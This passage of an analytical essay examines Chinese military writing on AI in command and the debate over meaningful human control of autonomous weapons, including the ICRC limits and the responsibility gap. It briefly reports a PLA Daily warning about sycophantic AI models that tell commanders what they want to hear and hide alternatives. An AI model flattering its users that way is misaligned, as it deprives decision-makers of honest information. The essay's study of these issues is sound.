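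Another article in the sample appears to be stricter, keeping people in control of autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop. That would presumably save the memorial. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnote for the article cites a book chapter about Chinese emigrants, evidently by mistake, so readers can't tell who wrote the article.

Dong Wei and Gao Kai come closest to describing the brigade commander's actual order. They leave "targeting" to people but assign reconnaissance to the weapons. If the drone finds the gun, the person who did the targeting can only have named a type of object and an area.

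Fu, Yang and Xu give people a less direct role. In their model, a person decides that the enemy's artillery must be silenced, and the machines work out the rest using software and data that people gave them. Li Minghai expects the roles to reverse eventually, with the brigade's staff assisting a system that makes the decisions.

Some of the same writers appear on both sides of the argument over whether machines will replace people. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Li Minghai for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity and for the prediction that machines will push people out of the loop. They list Chai Shan, and also Fu, Yang and Xu, among the writers who insist that people will always be the decisive factor. He Lei argues that intelligent weapons will always need people but also predicts that autonomous systems will replace people wherever possible.

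These writers may not be contradicting themselves, because some of them distinguish between present and future machines, or between strategy and tactics. But their articles show that accepting the slogan commits a writer to very little. "Intelligent Warfare, What Stays the Same", by Fu and colleagues, includes the decisive role of people among the things that do not change, even though people no longer choose any targets in the warfare it describes.

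Descriptions that sound more official are no more specific. According to Mayer, *Science of Military Strategy* treats human-machine collaboration as a way to gain a decision advantage over the enemy. Iida found that PLA writers expect humans and machines to make decisions jointly. Both descriptions could fit any row of the table.

### Since 2020: firmer assurances and more automation

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, repeated the exercise for 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he reviewed all of the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published that year, about 370, and found that 132 dealt with intelligentization. Military decision-making was the most common use he counted, with 40 articles, compared with 27 for unmanned weapons.

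Some of the 2023 writers expect AI to take over command in three phases:

1. AI improves human decisions. A commander preparing for battle asks a language model about similar wars in the past.
2. AI does the planning. The commander gives guidance, and the model drafts the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operation.
3. AI works through the entire process, from planning to combat, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

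They cite exam results to show that the last phase is coming. AI had outscored more than 90 per cent of the people who took the American bar exam, so they reason that it could well surpass most commanders. This inference is weak because an exam has agreed answers and no opponent trying to mislead the candidate. Their better argument is based on AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo. They argue that if an AI can discover tactics humans have never used in war, perhaps only another AI can defeat it.

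In other articles from the same year, writers reach the opposite conclusion. They want a human in the loop because AI has no empathy and does not understand the laws of war. Some expect people to remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield until a technological singularity.

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers of AI and is betting on it anyway. One of the articles he read defends the bet by analogy with London in the early twentieth century, where manure from 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced them. The article suggests that AI's present defects might also disappear when the form of war changes. That is possible, but the analogy works only in hindsight, and cars brought problems of their own.

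*China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) reports that a PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 recommended that "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and human commanders would make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors in systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The article defended human command on grounds of responsibility as well as skill, arguing that AI can't reflect on what it has done or answer for it.

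The formula "humans plan and AI executes" does not specify who chooses the target. If choosing it is part of planning, a person must pick each target, but if it is part of execution, the formula exactly describes Dong Wei and Gao Kai's weapons. The article also claims that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to human operators. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode does not, unless an operator's failure to intervene counts as a decision.

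The argument from responsibility also does not require a commander to approve each attack. A commander can be answerable for releasing 40 drones without having seen any of their targets. In 2018, Chen Cong proposed instead that the developer should be liable where a system decides without people, as in some air defence. The later position in PLA Daily keeps liability with the commander, which at least gives commanders a reason to care what the machine does.

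In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

Most of that rise reflects a growing interest in AI. The number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share containing the assurance rose only from about one in 21 to one in 16. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as fast as the number of assurances. Lim counted keywords rather than classifying articles by hand, so the count may include articles that use "human-in-the-loop" to discuss people leaving the loop.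 The figures still show that the paper has not dropped the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

PLA researchers have been working on nearly every step of the targeting cycle. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-related newspapers and 16 academic journals, dating from January 2024 to July 2025. The technical papers deal with finding, classifying and tracking targets, guiding missiles, dividing tasks within a swarm and planning fire.

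In January 2025, officers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed a system modelled on the way an app dispatches orders. One of them, Gao Kai, has the same name as the co-author of the 2019 article and may be the same person. As Wang and colleagues translate the proposal, commanders would issue target lists in real time without saying which weapon should strike which target. The software would compare the available weapons and the damage each could do, assign the strikes, and "autonomously" close the kill chain, another name for the targeting cycle. People would apparently still write the list, or at least issue it, but nobody in the description checks whether a target has changed since it was listed.

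Supervising a swarm takes even more human attention. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. If each drone found one possible target an hour, the operator would have to decide on one every 18 seconds.

Still, the RAND team found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate many machines, and no published results from PLA units. They often had to work from abstracts and could not tell which papers mattered to the PLA. A journal article on swarm algorithms is good evidence that engineers are working on the problem, but readers can infer little from it about how a brigade will use the solution.

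PLA writers still disagreed in the second half of 2026. In August, Dmytro Syzov of the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported on two articles in *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology want people and machines to make better decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and make plans.

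"Military Rules Before Algorithms" (军规先于算法), published in PLA Daily on 1 October, argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, never through technology alone. A month later, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) described AI as transforming every stage of operations in an unprecedented way. The two articles are compatible, but neither offers much guidance on when an officer should let a machine fire.

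How much weight such articles deserve depends on what it takes to get one published. Many appear on PLA Daily's Military Forum page. The page has a standing column on intelligentized warfare, which had passed 70 instalments by April 2023, according to an introduction to an English translation of the January 2025 article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* calls such writings "not authoritative". Lim, however, stresses that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization.

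Both can be right. The paper has printed both Li Minghai's forecast of machine command and many promises that commanders will have the final say, so permission to publish can't mean that the PLA has adopted every idea. A line repeated in the paper for eight years is better evidence of the official position than any one article, though it still doesn't show what orders commanders receive.

### What the Party gains and loses

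The Party controls the PLA through people. Political commissars serve beside commanders, Party committees decide major questions in their units, and soldiers spend a good deal of time on political education. Weapons that choose their own targets affect this arrangement in two opposite ways.

Autonomous weapons cannot defect, and they also allow central direction because every copy of a program follows the same instructions. In the model of Fu, Yang and Xu, people contribute goals, software and data, which would let leaders in Beijing settle in advance much of what a distant brigade commander now decides. None of the articles described here recommends autonomy for that reason, but a leadership that distrusts its officers would almost certainly notice the possibility.

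The Party would also lose some of the military benefit of political indoctrination. The PLA has traditionally counted indoctrination and the will to fight among its advantages over better-equipped enemies, and Ma Rongsheng still lists "indestructible political beliefs" and heroism among the things that let a weaker force win. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out in the CNA study that widespread autonomy could reduce the effect of both. Drones have no beliefs to motivate them, so if machines do most of the fighting, the soldier's readiness to die matters less and the engineer's ability matters more, the opposite of what the PLA has taught since Mao. Indoctrination would still matter for the engineers and officers who run the machines, and for a population that has to endure a long war.

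The Party wants politically reliable soldiers, but the RAND team looked for PLA work on "politically reliable" AI and found none. Over the same period, civilian authorities were regulating AI-generated content, with penalties for output that defames the PLA. The team suggests that the PLA may simply assume its systems conform. That assumption is reasonable for software that recognizes guns, but less safe for a language model that drafts plans and summarizes intelligence, because such a model can make politically convenient errors.

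In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports on a June 2026 PLA Daily article about AI models that tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly false. The article warns that such models could confirm commanders in choices they have already made and hide the alternatives. Machines, like human staffs, can therefore be too obedient.

This is especially relevant now because Xi has been removing his senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. Both sat on the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and Liu headed its Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim argues that officers who have seen their superiors removed will report what their leaders want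 to hear. The commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results.

False reports would then become data for the software that advises commanders. Lim limits this danger to systems that depend on human reports, such as those that assess readiness or supplies. Inflated readiness reports don't affect targeting software much, because it learns mostly from sensor data such as overhead images of tanks. PLA Daily has published about 340 articles that connect AI with data quality, but Lim found none that connects bad data with the purges. The writers may not see the link, or they may be unable to publish it.

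### Does Beijing want soldiers out of decisions?

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, the Georgetown researchers who studied the PLA's requests for bids, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. By Lim's account, they argue that the leaders may therefore use AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. A reader could easily infer from this that Beijing wants its soldiers out of decisions altogether.

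A leader who doubted both the competence and the loyalty of his officers could plausibly find software attractive. The PLA itself complains of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. General Zhu, a serving officer, recommended something close to this in a leading military journal by calling for automated decisions. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo in July that combat capability remains the ultimate test of modernization, which is a strong reason to use machines if they win.

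In their published work, Chinese military writers mostly want humans to stay in command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article in their sample that proposed AI as a remedy for the five incapables. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders, and repeated statements that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Researchers in the journals that the RAND team read want to train officers to use AI well. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that users must understand AI's limits and settle who is accountable, because a model can't take responsibility.

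These texts could be meant to reassure readers at home or abroad, and a newspaper article does not bind the military to anything. Lim also notes that when officers defend the commander's authority, they are defending their own profession. More than 20 times as many of the articles argue for that authority in operational terms as in terms of Party control. An officer corps that fears both algorithms and purges has good reason to write that experienced commanders are indispensable, which makes its writing poor evidence of what Xi intends.

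Even so, these sources do not show that Beijing aims to remove soldiers from decisions, and the official newspaper has for years argued against doing so. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Chinese writers and researchers widely accept that machines will do more of the searching, choosing and striking once a person has ordered the operation. This is compatible with both the assurances about final authority and the Party's interest in control.

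## What meaningful human control requires

Articles in PLA Daily promise that the human commander will have the final say, but they do not specify what the commander must know or do. In 2013, a British organization noticed the same omission in its own government's policy. That March, a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But two years earlier, his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be legal if the control system properly applied the laws of war.

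Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The organization, named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, pointed out that somebody always sets some of the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so a minister can truthfully say that people control the weapon even if nobody looks at a single target. It added the word "meaningful" to rule out such claims.

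Article 36 wanted people to control each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result. Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several target objects, but it held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for a timely look at the target and its surroundings.

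The idea spread quickly. IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* that Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights investigator, had told the Human Rights Council that people must keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". Of the 26 states in that debate, only Britain considered existing law sufficient. In November, Article 36 asked diplomats in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

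### Three accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the American analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from weapons that armies already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in control. They take the same view of crews who supervise automatic defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft. At least 30 countries had such defences at the time.

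They contrast these cases with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human being has fired it, but with no idea at what or why. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
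3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

This is deliberately looser than a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want to restrict such weapons. The group asked for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object to the last requirement because even a stone from a sling can't be called back.

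In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account on the philosophy of free will. One influential view in that field is that for a person to be responsible for an action, the process behind the decision must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. They apply this view to decisions made partly through a machine and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

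They call one of these conditions *tracking*. The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Besides producing good results, it must behave differently when the reasons or the facts are different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

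The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

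The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report on what human control consists of in practice. According to SIPRI's summary, control depends on the weapon's design, the environment in which people use it and how they interact with it.

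The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The ICRC (2021) therefore wants limits on everything the user can still choose. Under its policy, weapons would attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and never people. They would operate for a limited time, in a limited area without civilians, and on a limited scale. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

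Limits on a weapon's search time and area restore some of the knowledge users lose by not choosing the target. A weapon that searches a 10 km by 10 km square for eight hours covers 25 times the area for 16 times as long as one that searches a 2 km by 2 km square for half an hour. A commander who saw the smaller square from the air shortly before the launch probably still knows what is in it when the weapon strikes.

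### The forty drones again

The three accounts lead to different verdicts on the brigade commander's 40 drones. The drones hunt self-propelled guns until dusk without further contact, and they destroy the war memorial in the village and kill the family beside it.

Horowitz and Scharre's conditions could allow this attack, since they don't require the commander to know each target. If the staff had looked for villages, knew from tests how often the drones mistake other objects for working guns, and had good grounds to consider the expected harm lawful, then the commander was in control and hitting the memorial was an accident. If nobody had checked whether the square contained a village, the commander lacked the information to judge whether the attack was lawful.

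Careful staff work would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven by itself. The commander wants to destroy guns because the enemy can fire them, but the drones respond to the shape of a gun. They would attack a memorial, a museum piece or a burnt-out wreck just as readily, much as the wolf program responded to snow. The army could solve this with better recognition software, or by keeping the drones away from places where such objects stand. (The two philosophers suggest something similar for driverless cars that cannot cope with cyclists, namely separate lanes.)

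The ICRC's limits allow self-propelled guns as a type of target, but they rule out the attack because there are civilians in the square, the drones hunt for hours and nobody can switch them off. The commander could comply by choosing a wood without houses, cutting the search to half an hour and keeping a radio link to switch the drones off. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, consider a general requirement to be able to abort an attack unrealistic.

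The accounts also disagree about a commander who launches the drones knowing that they will hit the memorial and kill the family. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this attack can be under meaningful human control, since the drones do what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. The ICRC's limits would still forbid it. The philosophers are describing when an attack is somebody's own act, even if that act is a crime, while the ICRC is trying to prevent the harm. Horowitz and Scharre want to keep the use of weapons lawful and someone answerable for it, without outlawing weapons that armies have used for decades.

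### Does the law need a person's judgment?

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose basing the requirements for human control on three reasons for wanting it: compliance with the rules of war, responsibility and human dignity. From these they conclude that people should catch the machine's failures, answer for its actions and act as moral agents where lives are at stake.

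The argument from law, in the form closest to Article 36's, goes like this:

1. The rules on proportionality and precautions address the people who plan and decide on attacks.
2. Nobody can apply these rules mechanically, because no formula tells an attacker how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage.
3. Applying them therefore takes moral judgment, which machines do not have.
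4. So a person must make this judgment for every attack.

The British defence ministry's 2011 note contains the obvious objection to requiring human control, which is that a control system complies with the law if it assesses distinction and proportionality properly, whatever goes on inside it. The ministry admitted that this would be difficult, but expected sufficiently capable AI in less than 15 years, or by 2026. Horowitz and Scharre raise the objection in general terms, asking what problem a requirement of human control would solve if a future weapon already met every requirement of the law.

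Article 36 replied that proportionality is not a technical problem with a correct solution. States and lawyers disagree about what to weigh, and the law develops as people make and defend their own decisions and criticize those of others. It added that choosing to obey the law has value only if the one choosing is free to break it, and that nobody would want a weapon with that freedom.

The point about freedom is the weaker part of this reply. The family beside the memorial would want the drone to spare them whether or not it was free to do otherwise, and a machine that reliably spared civilians would be preferable to a soldier who sometimes chose not to. The stronger point is that someone has to be able to explain and defend the judgment. If a court asks why three civilian deaths were acceptable for one gun, a model's score can show what the weapon calculated, but somebody still has to defend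 the decision to rely on that calculation.

However, the argument does not show that a person must look at every gun. A commander who knows that an artillery battery is firing from an empty plain can make one judgment about whether destroying all its guns is proportionate. In the square with the village, one judgment cannot cover both the guns in the woods and anything that looks like a gun next to a house. The law requires a person to make a separate judgment wherever the balance of harm and advantage might differ, and how often that happens depends on the place.

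### Who answers for the family in the village?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic argument from responsibility in 2007. Roughly, it runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for the choices of a weapon that learns, particularly if they warned that it might attack the wrong target.
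3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target and the commander could not predict the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that prevents it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, raise the same worry, quoting an old IBM training manual's advice that a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. They also warn of a "moral buffer" between people and what their weapons do.

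The premise about the commander is the most doubtful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A commander who releases drones that may hit the wrong thing has likewise decided to take that risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss Roorda's legal version of this objection. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for planning attacks will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons do what the commanders intend, and that commanders who ignore the procedures are clearly to blame.

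The two philosophers agree that a commander can be in control without being present at the attack, but they doubt that commanders will understand the risk they are taking. They cite the war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before releasing such a weapon, including how well it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

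They also describe how a gap can arise without anyone behaving badly, because no one person both understands the danger and feels answerable for it. The programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but assume the commander will allow for them. The commander accepts responsibility for using the weapon but, because of poor training, overestimates what it can do. In the memorial example, the engineers might know that the drones cannot tell a working gun from an old one on a plinth, while the commander believes they can.

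An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes looking for the people responsible across a weapon's whole life, from the political decision to build it to its testing and the training of its users. The essay describes this as more promising than looking only at the moment of use, when control may be nearly impossible. Air crash investigators do something similar when they establish whether the cause was human or technical error and then go through the records to find who was responsible.

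This would help an investigator in the village a good deal. Records of who tested the drones, what they tested them on, and who told the commander about the results would identify a few of the people behind the weapon and their duties. But this assigns responsibility more than it gives anyone control over the attack, since an engineer who approved the software three years earlier could not have known about the family.

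Sparrow's argument is therefore strong against using an autonomous weapon that nobody in charge understands, but weak against using a well-tested one under a trained commander who accepts the risk. The law might not punish that commander, however, because command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate.

### Does death by algorithm violate dignity?

Both of these arguments would lose force if machines became more reliable and armies kept better records. Opponents who object in principle want an argument that would survive such improvements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See among those who think it wrong to let a machine control the life and death of a human being, however advanced the machine. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

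1. Respect for human beings requires that whoever chooses a person to kill recognizes that this is a person, whose life has value.
2. A machine registers shapes, heat and movement, and does not understand what a life or a death is.
3. A machine that selects a person to kill therefore treats that person as a mere object.
4. So people must not leave the choice to a machine, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

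Ordinary warfare is the main difficulty for this argument. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates does not recognize anybody as a person, and soldiers who kill out of hatred may know exactly whom they are killing. It is hard to see why their victims die with more dignity than people killed by an autonomous drone. Also, if autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians, a rule against them would mean that the civilians they would have spared die for a principle they might not share.

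One reply is that artillery does not pick out individuals, whereas a weapon that hunts people has to sort them into those it will kill and those it will not, by their clothes, their movements or something in their hands. No person considers whether a man with a long object on his shoulder is a fighter or a farmer, or whether he is trying to surrender. This reply works better than saying that somebody decided the artillery attack was worth the deaths it would cause, because the commander of the 40 drones decided that too.

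This is a good reason to treat weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target objects, as the ICRC does. The argument applies much less when the target is a missile or a gun. It doesn't even account for what went wrong in the village, where the drone aimed at a piece of metal and the family died because they were next to it.

### What people in nine countries find acceptable

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to public conscience. This appeal has a legal basis in the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that refers to humanity and the public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. What the public thinks is partly an empirical question, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides recent evidence. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine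 countries. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were not lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

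The table gives the average answers for three of the uses and for that statement.

| Country | Finding supply routes | Identifying air-strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement: never without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
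| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, apparently by mistake.) Across the nine countries, agreement that machines should never decide about life and death averaged 6.0, yet the autonomous weapon, which makes such decisions, averaged 4.5, slightly on the "appropriate" side.

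People may agree with a moral principle more readily than they apply it. The question's wording probably matters too, since it described a *defence* system and "enemy units", which could mean vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition would count for more if the question described an offensive weapon.

The averages may also overstate support because people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to say they were unable to assess any of the six uses. The share of respondents who gave this answer ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France.

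Respondents who rated the benefits of AI in general one point higher scored 0.45 points higher on average support for the six military uses, and those who scored one point higher on hawkishness scored 0.17 points higher. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had practically no association with support for the six uses together (−0.01), but it predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon alone. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, perhaps because they feared that an enemy would have it.

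People who appeal to public conscience can therefore cite a consistent preference for human control over lethal force, including in China, but not a general rejection of autonomous weapons. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people might judge a defence system differently. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so the ranking in the table matters less than the pattern all the countries share.

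### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" have a point that people use it to mean different things. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that many speakers had dropped Article 36's words "over individual attacks". Without those words, they could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition, and report that the United States criticizes the term as subjective and ambiguous. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports the requirement but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined further, and proposes a three-factor test.

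The vagueness of "meaningful human control" matters most when the phrase has to define what a law would prohibit. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, nobody can say whether the 40 drones are fully autonomous without first defining meaningful control.

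Vague words are common in the laws of war, though. An attacker must not cause "excessive" harm and must take all "feasible" precautions, and commanders apply both standards without a number for either. Some cases are also easy to judge, since a soldier with a sword clearly has control and the person with the light bulb doesn't. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more precise than "meaningful". Article 36 itself accepted "significant", "appropriate" or "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful".

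The comparison with "excessive" is a little too generous to "meaningful", because military lawyers have had decades of cases and manuals to give "excessive" some definition. "Meaningful" has no such history, and a government could promise meaningful control as easily as Lord Astor promised human control. The ICRC's approach largely avoids the problem by specifying things an inspector could check, such as how long the weapon searches, over what area, for which objects and whether anyone can switch it off. States would still have to agree on the figures, and a half-hour search might be far too long in a town and needlessly short at sea.

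### Does close control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

If a person had to approve each attack, armies would lose much of what they want from autonomy. A drone that lost its radio link would have to return or crash, and the lone operator of a 200-drone swarm would soon be approving attacks without being able to judge them.

How serious this is depends on the kind of control people demand. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions require money and time for testing and training before the battle, but hardly slow a weapon down once it is in use. They also reflect an interest that armies already have, since armies have little use for a weapon they cannot control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers can combine high autonomy with human control, provided that the machine responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it.

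The ICRC's limits would constrain militaries more. A missile defence like the Phalanx could operate within most of them, because it protects a small area for a short time against plainly military objects, and its crew can switch it off. Drones that search a wood for half an hour could still find their targets without a pilot for each drone. But requiring that a weapon can be switched off conflicts with wanting drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams the link. A short time limit, after which each drone lands or disables itself, would be a partial substitute, though it would not protect civilians who entered the wood before the limit expired.

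The limits would also rule out some uses altogether, such as drones that circle over a city for days and attack whatever matches a description. The laws of war already require armies to give up some militarily useful attacks, so the fact that an army would lose some military advantage is not in itself an objection to the limits.

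## Whether commanding a mission amounts to controlling each attack

Some military writers think people can keep authority over autonomous weapons by commanding them instead of controlling each attack. A general who orders a brigade to take a hill does not approve each shot but is still in command. If a weapon can take the brigade's place, people who demand control over each attack may be asking for something commanders never had.

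### Command without control

Soldiers usually say "command and control" as a single phrase, and official definitions often combine the two. The Pentagon's dictionary defines the pair as a commander's "exercise of authority and direction" over forces carrying out a mission. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses this definition.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australian doctrine separates command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organization does.

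In the debate over autonomous weapons, "control" usually means a direct role in the use of force. It is clearest here to define command as setting a mission's aims, limits and forces and answering for the result, and control as shaping or stopping a particular use of force.

Command and control do not always go together. A drone pilot controls a drone but may command nobody. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with something through negligence. The navy relieves her of command, because a captain answers for the ship even when she is not on the bridge. Filler uses the example to argue, correctly, that commanders who delegate a task keep the responsibility for it. But the captain was not controlling the ship, so the example also shows that a person can answer for an event without controlling it.

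### How an air strike spreads decisions among many people

Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that people look for control in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 that bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night.

Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve a compound as the target before take-off. The pilot receives its description and coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot then flies within bombing range, typically without seeing the compound because of cloud. A computer indicates when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law.

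This pilot looks uncomfortably like the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Ekelhof answers that control belongs to the military organization, which distributes it among many people at different stages of the targeting cycle. Ekelhof develops this argument more fully in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) and concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* goes back even further, to the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who allowed it into the area.

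Ekelhof's account of how air forces work is convincing, and anyone who looks only at the operator will misjudge how much control humans have. But everyone in the F-16 example was dealing with the same compound. People identified it and estimated the harm to its neighbours, and a commander approved it as a target. A weapon that searches for a type of target can attack one that nobody has individually assessed or approved.

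| Decision | Bombing the compound | Releasing weapons to hunt a type of target |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing to attack | Commander and staff | Commander and staff |
| Which particular object | Commander and staff | The weapon |
| Whether civilians are close to that object | Staff, before take-off | Nobody, beyond a general check of the area |
| When to strike it | The pilot, on a computer's suggestion | The weapon |
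| Who answers for the result | The commander | The commander |

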